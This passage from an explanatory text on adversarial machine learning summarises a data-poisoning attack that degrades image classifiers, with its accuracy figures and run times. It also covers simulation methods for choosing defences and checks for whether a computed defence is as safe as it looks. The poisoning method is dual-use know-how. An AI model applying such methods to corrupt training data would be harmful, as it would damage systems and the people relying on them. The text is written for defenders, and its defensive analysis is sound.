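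The second term estimates how retraining on slightly different data would change the weights, and therefore the error. This avoids storing a simulated search but requires the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Lu and colleagues avoid writing it out by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the matrix's products with vectors.

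One attack alternates between improving the poisoned data and retraining the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, adding 3 per cent false images cut one network's accuracy from 69.4 to 65.2 per cent and a larger one's from 95.0 to 89.4 per cent. Poisoning the larger network took 162 hours. The retraining steps were essential. On handwritten digits, the attack lowered a simple network's accuracy by 1.50 points with 20 retraining steps per round, but by only 0.02 points with none.

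### Sampling decisions and outcomes together

Gradient methods need smooth payoffs that are easy to compute. If outcomes are partly random, the defender can instead estimate each expected payoff by simulation, but enumeration then requires many draws for each pair of policy and attack. With 1,000 policies, 1,000 attacks and 100 draws per pair, the defender needs 100 million draws.

Augmented probability simulation, which can search for good attacks, can also solve the defender's side. Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games*, run one simulation inside another:

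1. Propose a new defence close to the current one.
2. Run an inner simulation of the same kind to find the attacker's best response to it.
3. Draw a random outcome, given that defence and attack.
4. If the defender's utility is higher than before, adopt the new defence. If it is lower, adopt it with probability (new utility)/(old utility).
5. Repeat many times, discard the early draws, and choose the defence that comes up most often.

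As with attacks, the simulation visits each defence in proportion to its expected utility. All utilities must be positive, so a defender who measures losses has to subtract them from a constant. Suppose the defender can either always inspect Thursday, with a loss of 3.25, or always inspect Wednesday, with a loss of 3.81. If utility is 5 minus the loss, the simulation spends 60 per cent of its time on Thursday. Raising the utilities to the 10th power increases this to 98 per cent. If utility is 100 minus the loss, the simulation divides its time almost equally between the two choices, and reaching 98 per cent requires raising the utilities to about the 665th power.

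Ekin and colleagues compared this simulation method with enumeration in a game where each side decides what share of its resources to commit. Enumeration found the best defence to within 0.1 in 0.007 seconds, while the simulation took 0.24 seconds. To find it to within 0.01, enumeration took 13.5 seconds and the simulation took 2.5 seconds. The defender's expected utility was so flat near its peak that the more precise simulation used its 6,000th power. The simulation doesn't have to try every combination, but it may miss the best region if it uses too few draws.

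When the attacker's aims and beliefs are unknown, the inner simulation first draws them at random, as in adversarial risk analysis (ARA). *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2025) extends this to games with several stages. For example, a forecaster might inspect Wednesday's price and use the result to decide whether to inspect Thursday's.

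The user supplies the defender's utilities and probabilities, distributions over the attacker's utilities and probabilities, and a diagram showing who makes each decision and with what information. The method works backwards through the diagram, finding the best final decision for each situation that could precede it, then the best earlier decisions. Like other adversarial risk analysis (ARA) methods, it first solves the attacker's problem to estimate the probability of each attack, then solves the defender's problem to recommend a defence.

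Camacho and colleagues demonstrate the method on a disinformation campaign and prove that, under mild conditions, it converges to the best defence for the given inputs, though those inputs may be wrong. The simulated attacker also assumes that the defender doesn't reason strategically, so the method as presented leaves out attackers who expect a strategic defender.

### Checking a computed policy

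Whichever method produced the policy, the defender should rerun the attack search on it from several starting points. A search can miss the best attack, so the damage it finds is only a lower limit on what the best attack could do, and a weak search makes the policy look safer than it is.

It can also lead to the wrong audit. For example, suppose the training history is 4, 2, 1 and an attacker can change any one value by up to 2. The defender's search starts by raising a value slightly and continues in that direction only while the damage grows.

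| Falsified value | Largest change in forecast found by raising it | True largest change |
|---|---|---|
| First (4) | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Middle (2) | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Last (1) | 1.60 | 1.60 |

With two audits, this defender checks the first and last values and expects the forecast to move by at most 0.13. The attacker lowers the middle value to zero and moves the forecast by 0.50. If the defender had run a second search that started by lowering each value, it would have checked the middle and last values and limited the change to 0.25. The risk increases with the number of policies compared, because the policy with the lowest estimated loss may be the one whose loss the search underestimated most.

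Lu and colleagues compared two data poisoning attacks on a convolutional network. The older back-gradient attack ran for 2,153 hours and reduced the network's accuracy by 0.09 points, while their own attack took 75 hours and reduced it by 1.11 points. A defender who had tested the network only with the older attack would have thought it almost immune.

The defender should also compare the policy with simple alternatives, such as picking records at random with equal probability. In the two-day example, replacing a fixed Thursday inspection with a fair coin toss cuts the worst expected loss from 3.25 to 1.91, and choosing the best odds cuts it to 1.75. Randomising at all therefore provides about 90 per cent of the benefit, and choosing the odds well provides the rest. For this comparison, the defender has to recalculate the attacker's best response to each policy. An attack designed for a defender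 who always inspects on Thursday causes the coin-tossing defender an expected loss of only 1.63, which makes the coin toss look better than the best policy.

Another check is to vary the limit on the attack. With a linear forecaster and a quadratic limit, changing the overall limit doesn't affect which inspection is best, but with falsified training data it may. In the history 3, 1, 2, the defender should inspect the middle value if the attacker can change one value by up to 1. If the limit is 3, the first value becomes the most dangerous, because lowering it almost to zero raises the forecast from 1 to 4.2.

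Assumptions about the attacker's aims also need testing, because they can change the best defence. In an example from Ekin and colleagues, a company worth €7 million chooses among ten levels of protection, from 0 to 9. Against one assumed attacker, the best choice is level 8, the cheapest level that deters an attack. When they varied the attacker's appetite for risk and beliefs about success 10,000 times, level 8 was best in only 25 per cent of cases and level 9 in 42 per cent.

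Level 8 only narrowly deters the assumed attacker, whose risk coefficient is 1. An attacker with a coefficient above about 1.15 would attack. ARA allows for any coefficient from 0 to 2, and its solution is level 9, which costs €50,000 more but deters every attacker in that range who judges the chance of success correctly.
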